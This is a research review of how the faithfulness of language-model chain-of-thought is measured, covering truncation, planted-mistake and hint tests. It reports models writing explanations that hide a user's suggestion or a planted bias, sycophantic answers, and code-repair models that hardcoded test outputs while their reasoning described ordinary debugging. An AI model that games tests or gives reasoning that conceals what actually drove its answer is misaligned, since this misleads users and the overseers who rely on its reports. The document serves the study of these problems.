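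A similar test on science questions is less convincing. When given facts from an unrelated problem, the one-pass model got 30.0% of questions right and the three-part system got 9.4%. But guessing among four choices would get about 25% right, and only the three-part system could decline to answer.

Creswell and Shanahan's design requires each selected statement to come from the original list or from an earlier inference. The system broke this rule on about 1% of science problems, probably because of badly formatted output. The design does not guarantee that each inference follows logically, but hiding the question removes one cause of invalid inferences. An older system that was shown the target statement sometimes wrote a final inference that helped with the answer but did not follow from the facts it had selected.

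### Letting a program compute the answer

Software can also take over the last step. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023), a language model translated each question into a program, which ordinary software then ran to get the answer. With GPT-4 and Codex, this method reached at least 95% accuracy on six datasets. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and states that the system's reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct".

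Running a program to get the answer guarantees that the program is an accurate record of how the answer was computed, even if it misrepresents the question. For the ferries, the model might write a program that compares 6 with 9 and prints the company with fewer accidents. The program misrepresents the question, but running it does produce the answer Alder. Execution doesn't guarantee anything about how the model came to write the program. A model that had already settled on Alder could write a program that just prints "Alder", with comments describing a careful comparison of accident rates. Those comments would have no effect on the output, but they could mislead a reader.

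*Faithfulness as Information Flow* trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to write programs that just listed the expected output for each test. Anyone reading the programs could see this, but after ordinary training the models' chains of thought almost never disclosed it and described routine debugging instead.

Accidental translation errors are common enough that newer systems try to work around them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can badly distort the result, and that some problems lose so much information in translation that they become unsolvable. Translating the question several times and taking the most common answer should reduce random errors, but not a bias that affects every translation in the same way. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026)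 presents a system that loosens the logical constraints when a translation fails. The language model can still make mistakes, even though the solver is deterministic.

### Separate contexts and repeated errors

Research on factual errors offers separate evidence that hiding text from a model changes what it writes. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check the draft, answer them, and revise the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago.

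"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" tests several versions of its method with Llama 65B. In the joint version, the model answers the checking questions with its draft still in the context. The two-step version removes the draft but keeps the questions together, and the factored version gives each question its own context. Another version adds a step to the factored method in which the model explicitly compares each answer with the draft.

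| Version | People born in a city (precision) | Wikipedia categories (precision) | Short factual questions (F1) | Biographies (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored with comparison | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Precision is the share of listed names that are correct. F1 combines precision with the share of correct answers the model found. FactScore is the percentage of stated facts that an automatic checker marks as supported.

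Hiding the draft helped on every task. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to repeat errors it can see, and the two-step results support that explanation. On the two list tasks, hiding the draft accounted for most or all of the gain over the joint version, and also separating the questions made little further difference. The list tasks had only 55 or 56 questions each, so the small differences between the two-step and factored versions are weak evidence that either is better. On the lists of people born in a city, the factored version raised precision by cutting the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.79, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

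The wording of the checking questions also mattered. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions that contained the claim from the draft. The joint version, in which the model could see the draft, had a precision of 0.15 with both types of question. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a subquestion's wording can suggest an answer even in a fresh context.

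These experiments measured whether the answers were true, so they are only indirect evidence about faithfulness. They also found that separation helped less than explicit comparison. On biographies, hiding the draft raised the joint version's score by about 3 points. Having the model explicitly compare its separate answers with the draft added nearly 8 more, although this required showing it the draft again. Requiring the model to write out how the subanswers lead to the final answer during recomposition might bring a similar benefit.

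### What experiments should find

If this account is right, a wrong answer suggested in the question should sway factored decomposition less than CoT or CoT decomposition. The suggestion should still have some effect through the choice of subquestions and recomposition. CoT decomposition has no structural advantage over plain CoT here, so it could do better or worse depending on the model.

The protection should also depend on where the bias comes from. A fresh context leaves out a user's remark, but a stereotype learned in training remains in the model's weights. If a subquestion mentions the stereotyped group, separating the contexts should not help.

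Answers from factored decomposition should change more often than answers from CoT when experimenters cut or corrupt the written steps. The diagram supports this prediction less strongly, because the direct route from question to answer stays open at recomposition. If answers from CoT decomposition also change more often than those from CoT, hidden text cannot be the reason, since CoT decomposition hides none. The question-and-answer layout or the explicit links between steps would be a better explanation.

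An experimenter could also separately test the two remaining steps where bias could enter, choosing the subquestions and recomposing the answer. The model would write and answer subquestions for a neutral version of the ferry question, then recompose the answer from a version that includes the user's remark. Any shift towards Alder would have to come from recomposition. Including the remark only when the model chooses its subquestions would show how much of the bias enters at that step.

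## Experiments that cut or corrupt the written steps

You can test whether an answer depends on its written steps by changing the steps and asking for the answer again. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic devised four tests of this kind and used two of them to compare decomposition with plain CoT prompting. As the diagram of influences predicts, answers from factored decomposition changed most often. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from greater faithfulness.

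### Four ways to edit a chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter dialogue model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. Asked what share of all Huhulians have at least four, the model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%.

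In the early answering test, the experimenters cut the chain after each sentence and immediately asked for the answer. The first sentence about the Huhulians only repeats that 30% own a television. If the model already chose 7.2% at that point, the rest of the chain would not have determined its answer. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model writes it after the conclusion is settled.

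In the added-mistakes test, which checks for the same problem, a second model rewrote one sentence of the chain to include an error, and the first model continued from there. In one example, the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%. The error clearly affected the answer, as the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and then picked 4.67%.

The filler test replaces the whole chain with a row of dots to check whether extra tokens help even when their content doesn't matter. Each token gives the network another round of computation, and if that alone improved accuracy, the useful computation would not appear in the text. The dots did not raise accuracy on any of the benchmarks, even when the row was as long as the longest chain, and they lowered it slightly on some.

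The paraphrase test checks whether a model stores information in punctuation or word choices that no human reader would notice. The experimenters had a model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and then let the original model finish the chain. They reworded only the beginning because the last sentences nearly always state the answer. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the exact wording was probably not what made CoT useful.

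Lanham and colleagues meant each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not to prove that a chain is faithful. Later papers often use the same edits to score explanations. *CASE* (2026), for instance, reports the share of 500 answers that change when filler replaces the chain, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "...". These scores measure whether the answer changes, whereas the original filler test measured whether accuracy rises.

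### Differences between tasks and model sizes

Lanham and colleagues gave each benchmark a score for early answering and added mistakes. The score is zero if the edits never change an answer, and it rises with the number of answers they change.

| Benchmark | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Change with CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | +15.3 |
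| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | +0.8 |

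The chain of thought (CoT) changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC benchmarks. The scores have little to do with how much CoT improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest scores although CoT added only one point of accuracy, and HellaSwag scores above several benchmarks where CoT helped more. The scores follow the model's accuracy without CoT much more closely. The model seems to have relied on its chain when it could not otherwise answer the question.

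On the easiest benchmarks, a low score was almost inevitable. The model got about 96% of ARC Easy right both with and without a chain, so the two sets of answers had to agree on at least 92% of the questions. The model therefore didn't need the chain, but it may still have used the chain when it had one. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post that summarises both 2023 papers, treats an unchanged answer as only a possible sign of unfaithfulness.

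The same difficulty affects the study's best-known result, which is about model size. To save computing time, Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes only by how often they gave the same answer with and without a chain. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion, and on six of them it also changed its answer more often than smaller models. On addition problems, where the experimenters could control the difficulty, answers changed less often with larger models and with easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful explanations might do better with a model that is not the most capable one available.

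Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They found a similar pattern in some of them, but the turning point was not always near 13 billion parameters. In one family it came at about 1 billion. They also noticed that weak models often choose the same letter whatever the question says, which makes their answers look unaffected by the chain. To correct for this, they divided one rate by another:

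normalised score = (share of answers that are the same with and without CoT) / (share of letters that stay the same when the choices are shuffled)

After this correction, the weakest models no longer looked especially unfaithful. The normalised score was also closely related to accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation in a straight-line fit (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues concluded that how often answers change is a poor measure of faithfulness.

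Part of that correlation comes from the correction itself. Shuffling four choices means that a model that knows the right answer has to pick a different letter about three times out of four, so its score is divided by a small number and rises, while the score of a model that always picks A is divided by one and stays the same. Even without the correction, two sets of mostly correct answers will mostly agree, whatever produced them. Comparisons between models or benchmarks therefore mix up reliance on the chain with the ability to answer without it. Comparing prompts on one model and one set of questions avoids much of this problem.

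### Comparing three prompts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues made such a comparison with their Claude-based model, using 300 randomly drawn questions from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. HotpotQA consists of multi-hop questions, and they kept only those with a yes-or-no answer. StrategyQA also has yes-or-no questions, which require steps that the question doesn't spell out. They used the same best-of-five sampling for every prompt.

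For the truncation test, they cut each explanation after every step, put the shortened version back into the prompt, and asked for the answer without letting the model write any more reasoning. They then plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the explanation it had. The truncation score is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at 100%. If f_i is the fraction of the explanation that the model has after i steps, and m_i is the percentage of answers that match the original ones, the score is

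T = Σ_i (f_i − f_{i−1}) × [(100 − m_{i−1}) + (100 − m_i)] / 2

Suppose there are 100 explanations with three steps each. The model gives its original answer in 70 cases with no steps, 82 with one, 94 with two, and all 100 with the full explanation. The curve is therefore 30, 18, 6 and 0 points below the line. Each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, which runs from 0 to 1 here, so the three strips have these areas:

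- (30 + 18) / 2 × 1/3 = 8
- (18 + 6) / 2 × 1/3 = 4
- (6 + 0) / 2 × 1/3 = 1

The truncation score is 13. If the model had stayed at 70 matches until it had the last step, the strips would be 10, 10 and 5, and the score would be 25. So the score rises when more answers depend on the explanation, and when they depend on its later steps. It could not get near 100 in this study, because even a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will match its original answer about half the time. The score differs from step necessity, a measure applied to more recent models, which is the share of steps that change the answer when removed one at a time.

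For the corruption test, the experimenters had the same model, in a separate context, put a mistake into one step. The model then continued from that step using the original procedure, writing new steps and a new answer. They did this for three randomly chosen steps in each explanation and counted how often the answer changed.

| Format | Truncation score | Answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
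| CoT | 10.8 | 9.6% |
| CoT decomposition | 11.7 | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 20.5 | 33.6% |

CoT and CoT decomposition both keep everything in one context, so the first two rows differ mainly in layout. Changing the layout barely affected the truncation score, but it tripled the share of answers that changed when a mistake was added. Moving the subquestions into separate contexts then nearly doubled the truncation score and added only 4.9 points to the corruption result. The layout therefore accounts for about a tenth of factored decomposition's total gain over CoT on the truncation test and about four fifths on the corruption test.

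Layout matters much more on one test than on the other, perhaps because a missing step and a false step have different effects. If the date when The Shins formed is missing, the model can supply it from memory. But if the explanation gives a wrong date as the answer to a direct question, the model has to either follow the text or rely on its memory. The question-and-answer layout might make the model more likely to accept what is written, without making it any less able to fill a gap.

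The method of planting mistakes also varied between formats. For CoT, the model had to alter a statement, which could be a minor remark. For CoT decomposition, it had to keep the subquestion and change the answer. For factored decomposition, it received only the subquestion and an instruction to answer incorrectly. In both decomposed formats, the mistake was therefore always in the answer to a question the model had chosen to ask, which may have made it more likely to affect the final answer. However, one of the three examples in the prompt for CoT decomposition, as printed in the paper, contains no mistake. It gives the same correct list of prime numbers before and after the supposed change, which may have weakened some of the mistakes in that format.

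On all four benchmarks, planted mistakes changed the most answers with factored decomposition and the fewest with CoT. The effects were much smaller on OpenBookQA than elsewhere for all three formats, which fits its low scores in the earlier study. In the truncation test, the three formats gave more similar results on TruthfulQA than on the other benchmarks, though answers from factored decomposition still seemed to depend most on the written steps.

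### Repaired mistakes

A planted mistake may leave the answer unchanged either because the model ignores the text or because it corrects the text as it continues. In one CoT sample from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the question was what happens to someone who sees a full moon, and the planted sentence said that the person would turn into a wolf or werewolf. The model contradicted this sentence without commenting on it, writing that a full moon does not make people more likely to commit crimes and that "nothing special happens", and it kept its correct answer.

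Correcting an earlier mistake is much harder when the model answers a subquestion in isolation. If an earlier answer wrongly names Michael Jordan as the NBA's leading scorer, and the next subquestion asks who Michael Jordan's wife is, nothing in the new context shows that the name is wrong. Some of factored decomposition's higher sensitivity could therefore come from the model losing the chance to correct mistakes, which is not obviously an improvement in its explanations.

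Separate contexts do not prevent every repair, because the model can still react to a strange answer when it updates its list of subquestions. In the sample about the shoe that changes form, the planted answer was that this could not be called a melting range. The model had by then rejected every choice, so it wrote another subquestion asking whether none of them applied. The answer was "The melting range, or none of these", and the model kept its original choice. In the sample about spiders and eggplant farmers, the planted answer was that spiders do not eat pests. The model stopped there and changed its answer from yes to no.

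Other experiments show how common such repairs can be. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed a number in a calculation that the answer depended on, and had the model continue from the error. People then read every continuation for visible signs of a repair, such as an apology, a repeated calculation or the corrected number. The ranges below cover four benchmarks, for errors that raised a number by 1.

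| Model | Correct answer despite the error | Correct answer with a visible repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73–79% | 47–72% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58–68% | 1–5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32–62% | 2–7% |

Both columns are shares of all the altered solutions. When GPT-4 recovered, it usually corrected the error in writing. If the model corrects 6 to 5 and continues from 5, its answer may depend entirely on the corrected text, but the added-mistakes test would still count the answer as independent of the written reasoning. When Claude 3 Opus recovered, its chain almost always contained an error and then reached the right answer without explaining how. The test would be right to count these recoveries against the explanation. Nobody has reported how many of the 2023 Claude model's recoveries were of each kind, so it is hard to say how much they distort its CoT score.

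Yee and colleagues also found that models recovered more often from obvious errors. When they raised a number by 101 instead of 1, the three models still got between 79% and 100% of the problems right. Replacing ten characters at random earlier in the text also led to more recoveries. So a model's response to a planted mistake depends partly on how suspicious the text looks. The examples Radhakrishnan and colleagues used for planting mistakes included blue bananas and King Kong climbing the Eiffel Tower, which are easy to spot.

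It is also uncertain whether models treat their own mistakes the way they treat planted ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for mistakes that models made themselves and then silently corrected, which found them only on problems the model had probably seen during training. Tests with planted mistakes may therefore reveal more about how models handle odd text than about how they normally use their reasoning.

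The model's inability to see and correct earlier text cannot explain most of the gain from decomposition. In CoT decomposition, the model writes everything in one context, so it can still repair mistakes. Yet corrupting the steps changed 28.7% of its answers, compared with 9.6% for CoT. Using separate contexts came with a further increase of only 4.9 percentage points.

But the layout could discourage repairs in other ways. A list of questions and short answers has no obvious place to write that the previous answer was wrong. Later subquestions also tend to copy earlier answers, which repeats any mistake in them. Yee and colleagues found that on GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 79% of single calculation errors but only 26% of errors that appeared twice. If repetition has the same effect in CoT decomposition, lost self-correction could account for more than 4.9 points, even though everything the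 model has written remains in its context.

The truncation test avoids this objection because it adds nothing false that the model could repair and doesn't let the model write more reasoning after the cut. Factored decomposition still scored nearly twice as high as CoT on it. But the instruction to defer to the subanswers at recomposition complicates this result, because a model with only half of the subanswers may follow them to a poor conclusion. CoT decomposition has no such instruction, and its truncation score was barely above that of CoT. Adding the instruction to CoT decomposition, or removing it from factored decomposition, could show how much it matters.

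### From sensitivity to faithfulness

Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct access to the model's real reasoning, but say their conclusion rests on "multiple, fairly independent, lines of evidence", which include tests that plant a bias in the question as well as truncation and corruption. This is a reasonable reply to the self-correction objection, which applies to only one of the tests. But truncation and corruption are not very independent of each other. They use the same model, explanations and final-answer prompts, and both measure whether editing the text changes the answer. In the earlier study by Lanham and colleagues, the two tests ranked the eight benchmarks in almost the same order.

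Radhakrishnan and colleagues also argue that their corruption results probably understate the model's reliance on its steps. They examined the corrupted explanations and judged that over two-thirds contained errors that should almost certainly lead to a different answer. The errors in the rest may not have changed the answer even if the model followed its reasoning closely.

If the same estimate is right and two-thirds of the mistakes should change the answer, a model that always followed its steps would change at least 67% of its answers. The observed rates are at most about 14% of that rate for CoT, 43% for CoT decomposition and 50% for factored decomposition. So even in the best format, at least half of the answers that should have changed did not.

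The estimate is also a single figure for all three formats, although the mistakes were not made in the same way. If only 50% of the mistakes in CoT were serious enough to change the answer, compared with 80% in factored decomposition, the adjusted rates would be 19% and 42%. The rate for factored decomposition would still be higher, but by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 3.5. A separate count of serious mistakes for each format would have settled the size of the gap.

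*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) checked whether such tests can identify faithful explanations by giving two copies of a model different false beliefs. For instance, one copy is told that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other that London is. Both should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that mentions Berlin should be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score, and choosing at random would succeed half the time.

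On 200 multi-hop questions built from StrategyQA, the four tests succeeded between 44% and 55% of the time with two models, and none did significantly better than chance. On simple factual questions, the filler test succeeded 82% of the time with one model and 28% with the other. These versions of the tests measure changes in the probability of an answer. Versions that only record whether the answer changes did far worse, with success rates below 10% on the multi-hop questions. Ties probably explain much of that drop, because two explanations often both leave the answer unchanged, and the scoring counts this as a failure.

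This is a serious warning, but it does not overturn the comparison between prompts. Zaman and Srivastava mostly used ready-made explanations, so the models were responding to text they had not written. A model may also rely on a written statement that conflicts with its beliefs. A test of reliance would then correctly detect that reliance but fail to identify the explanation that matches the model's beliefs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared averages over 1,200 questions, so random errors in individual scores matter less. The warning applies most strongly to anyone using these tests to decide whether to trust one particular explanation.

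In at least one comparison, these tests find larger effects where models would be expected to rely more on their written steps. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave four open models the same questions in eight languages and replaced one word in each chain with its opposite. On questions that mainly require knowledge, this shifted the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from. On questions that mainly require reasoning, the average effect on the answer was about the same across languages. Models probably recall many facts in English but have to rely on their written reasoning for more of them in Yoruba. The comparison is limited because the models produced a usable chain and answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% in English.

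Resck and colleagues describe reliance as only one aspect of faithfulness. The explanation that compared only the two ferry companies' accident counts would probably do well on both the truncation and the corruption test, even though it leaves out the user's preference, which shaped it.

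## Experiments that plant a bias in the question

Experimenters can test whether an explanation omits something that influenced the answer by planting a bias in the question. They ask the question with and without the bias, check whether the answer changes, and look for any mention of the bias in the reasoning. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a user suggest a wrong answer, the suggestion affected factored decomposition least. It affected CoT decomposition more than it affected either plain CoT or answering from worked examples with no written reasoning.

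### The original design

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the method and tested it on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the user suggests that a certain choice is correct. In another, the experimenters reorder the choices in the worked examples so that the right answer is always A. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a suite of tasks, and that the chains of thought never mentioned the reordering. When a model switched to a wrong answer, it wrote a detailed argument for that answer. Both models are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the design.

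*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why such a chain counts as unfaithful. When given a neutral question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills usually reduce the available nutrients, which supported choice A. When the prompt was biased towards B, the model argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance. Each argument is coherent on its own, but someone who read only the second would wrongly expect the model to answer B to the neutral question too.

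To measure the effect, Chua and colleagues pick a wrong answer, push the model towards it, and calculate

biased reasoning rate = P(model picks that answer | biased prompt) − P(model picks that answer | neutral prompt)

The subtraction removes mistakes that the model would have made anyway. For GPT-3.5, the rate was 23 points when a user suggested the answer, 14 when the prompt included an irrelevant fact pointing to it, and 67 when the prompt included an argument for it. The researchers also read 1,040 responses that had followed a bias. The original GPT-3.5 acknowledged the user's suggestion in 4% of cases and the inserted argument in 4%, and the researchers found no acknowledgement of most of the other biases. Careful reading would not have caught every case, because on exam questions from MMLU, 27.2% of all GPT-3.5 responses to biased prompts contained biased reasoning that was logically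 valid and supported the answer.

### A user suggests the wrong answer

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran two of these tests on the same model and benchmarks they had used for the truncation and corruption tests. In the first, the user says a wrong choice is probably the answer and adds that they are curious what the model thinks. In the second, the answer to every worked example is A. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

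| Format | User suggests a wrong answer | Every worked example has answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no examples | −34.1 | – |
| Answer only, with examples | −16.6 | −7.1 |
| CoT | −21.3 | −1.2 |
| CoT decomposition | −29.1 | −2.8 |
| Factored decomposition | −9.2 | +2.1 |

The paper lists the −34.1 under a heading that covers both tests, but the figure must come from the suggestion alone, because a prompt without examples cannot contain a pattern of As. The paper also gives an average of the two tests for each format. For direct answers with examples it prints −10.5, but the two results average −11.85. CoT averages about −11.3, so it appears slightly more open to bias than answering directly if the printed average is used, and slightly less if the average is recalculated.

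Radhakrishnan and colleagues had thought CoT decomposition might reduce bias, but asking the subquestions in one context made the loss 7.8 points larger than with CoT. Moving them into separate contexts then made it 19.9 points smaller. The question-and-answer layout had accounted for most of the gain over CoT on the corruption test, but here it made the loss larger. Only the format with separate contexts did better than answering directly from examples.

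One possible reason is that a short answer to a direct question leaves little room to revise it. In a CoT chain, the model can weigh the user's view against other evidence over several sentences. If it instead generates a subquestion about whether the suggested choice fits and answers "Yes", the final answer follows from that subanswer without further weighing of evidence. A format that makes a model follow its written steps would then also make it follow a biased one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

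The suggestion also changed the most accurate format from CoT to factored decomposition. Subtracting each format's loss from its accuracy without a suggestion leaves about 73% for factored decomposition, 65% for CoT, 63% for direct answers with examples, and 57% for CoT decomposition. Someone who expects users to include their own guesses might therefore prefer factored decomposition for its accuracy alone.

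The separate contexts may not be the only cause, because the instruction to defer to the subanswers, which CoT decomposition lacks, would also help the model resist the user's suggestion.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the size of the losses. HotpotQA and StrategyQA had only two choices per question, so any change from a right answer was also a move to the suggested one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think this probably skewed the results for both benchmarks. With four choices, a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model switched to the suggested answer or to another wrong one. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes a more precise measure for questions with a correct answer. The experimenters suggest a choice that is neither correct nor the model's earlier answer, and count how often the model gives it.

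### Worked examples that always have answer A

The second test cannot show which reasoning format resists bias best, because the bias hardly affected any of them. The model lost 7.1 points when it answered directly and at most 2.8 when it wrote any kind of reasoning first. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain with factored decomposition to noise. A plausible explanation for the small losses is that a run of As mainly affects the choice of a letter, and a model that has just written about the content of the question can base its choice on that content instead.

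The test compared the formats fairly. The researchers rearranged the reasoning in the examples to match the new order of choices, so that a model eliminating choices one by one would still see them in sequence. They also dropped every question whose correct answer was A, since the pattern could only help the model on those.

Turpin and colleagues had found a larger loss with CoT (4.7 points), but they used a different model and different tasks. They also put all the worked examples in the user's message, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues laid them out as a conversation. In addition, dropping the questions with answer A removed half the data from the two yes-or-no benchmarks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the two figures.

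### A drop in sycophancy that the researchers did not count

In an appendix, Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe a less direct test. Users reveal their views on philosophy, politics or research on language processing while introducing themselves, then ask a related question. A sycophantic model gives the answer the user would like. The researchers used 200 questions on each subject and counted the answers that went against the user's view. A model that ignored the user's introduction should give such answers about 50% of the time.

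Factored decomposition again produced the highest share of non-sycophantic answers, at 14.7%, though this was still far from 50%. The share was 9.2% for direct answers without examples, 8.3% for direct answers with examples, 5.2% for CoT decomposition and 4.7% for CoT.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless declined to treat this as evidence of faithfulness, for two reasons. First, the test assumes that the reasoning conceals the user's influence, but the model's reasoning openly discussed the user and included attempts to infer what that person would think. Second, factored decomposition probably did better by accident. The model often failed to phrase its subquestions so that the answers would reveal the user's views, and without those views it couldn't adjust its final answer to match them.

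This was the right decision, and it exposes a weakness in using accuracy losses to measure faithfulness. If a model writes "this user is a conservative, so I will pick the conservative answer", its reasoning may be both faithful and sycophantic. In the suggested-answer test, the researchers relied on checking samples, where they never saw the model mention the suggestion. Without that check, a fall in accuracy would show only that the suggestion affected the model's answers.

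Training can also reduce a suggestion's influence. Chua and colleagues took reasoning that GPT-3.5 had written for neutral prompts, paired it with biased versions of those prompts, and trained the model on the pairs. The biased reasoning rate for a user's suggestion fell from 23 points to 3. The average rate for eight other biases, all absent from the training data, fell from 43 to 27. Like factored decomposition, this method reduces the influence on the answer, but neither is designed to make the model disclose any influence that remains.

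### Hint tests on reasoning models

More recent studies measure how often the model makes that admission, excluding cases where the hint made no difference. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked a model an MMLU question without a hint, then repeated it with one, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switched to D, a second model judged whether the chain of thought described the hint's effect. Repeating the professor's opinion was not enough.

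In one example, the question was which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, a reasoning model from the Qwen family correctly chose Mississippian. When told that a professor had chosen Hohokam, it wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. An unfaithful response to the same prompt said only that the Hohokam were known for building temple mounds.

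When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, Google's Gemini reasoning model 68%, and the Qwen model 47%. None of the seven ordinary models exceeded 13%. The rates depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the right choice in the worked examples and a possibly wrong one in the final question, the reasoning models described its influence between 17% and 35% of the time. When the user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", almost no model gave the objection as the reason for changing its answer.

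Chua and Evans also told the ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, but this did not significantly increase how often they acknowledged the cue. They suspect that training is partly responsible, because human raters and the reward models that imitate them may prefer a tidy argument to one admitting that the model deferred to the cue. As a rough check, they had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer. Excluding ties, it rated the response that did not acknowledge the cue higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the responses.

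Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reported lower rates. They used six kinds of hint, including answers hidden in metadata and in code for grading the test. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted the six hints for 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a written hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the variation.

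DeepSeek-R1 appears in several of these studies, and its results show how much the design matters.

| Study | Cases counted | DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answer followed one of six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Answer followed the professor | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | Answer followed the black square | 25% |
| Young | Answer followed one of five kinds of written hint | 74.8% |

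Young suggests three reasons for the gap with Chen and colleagues' results: the newer hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition can change the measured rate substantially. For the professor hint, a method that relied mainly on matching phrases such as "the professor believes" counted 97.3% of responses as acknowledging it. A judge that assessed whether the chain depended on the hint counted 53.9% of the same responses.

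A mention of the bias can mean several things. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes a scheme that sorts chains into three classes, depending on whether they rely on the bias, mention it but set it aside, or never mention it. If a model writes that it will disregard the professor and then gives the professor's answer anyway, a keyword search would score the chain as honest. Models can also write that the bias influenced them when it did not. Chua and Evans found that when the Gemini reasoning model wrote that the professor had changed its answer, the answer had changed only 24% of the time.

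How often models are found to acknowledge a hint also depends on which text researchers check. Many reasoning models write long "thinking" text before a shorter visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Words referring to the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of these cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who sees only the visible answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

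In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned the planted hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. This rate is not comparable with the others because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report. When a follow-up message asked whether they had noticed any hints, the models said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But a model can reread the question when answering the follow-up, so its "yes" doesn't establish what it used the first time.

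Mehta also told models to check each question for hints before answering. When a question contained a hint, the models always mentioned it, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. Their accuracy fell by 15.9 points, and they followed misleading hints more often. A prompt can therefore produce more disclosures without making them more reliable.

### Whether a faithful explanation has to mention the hint

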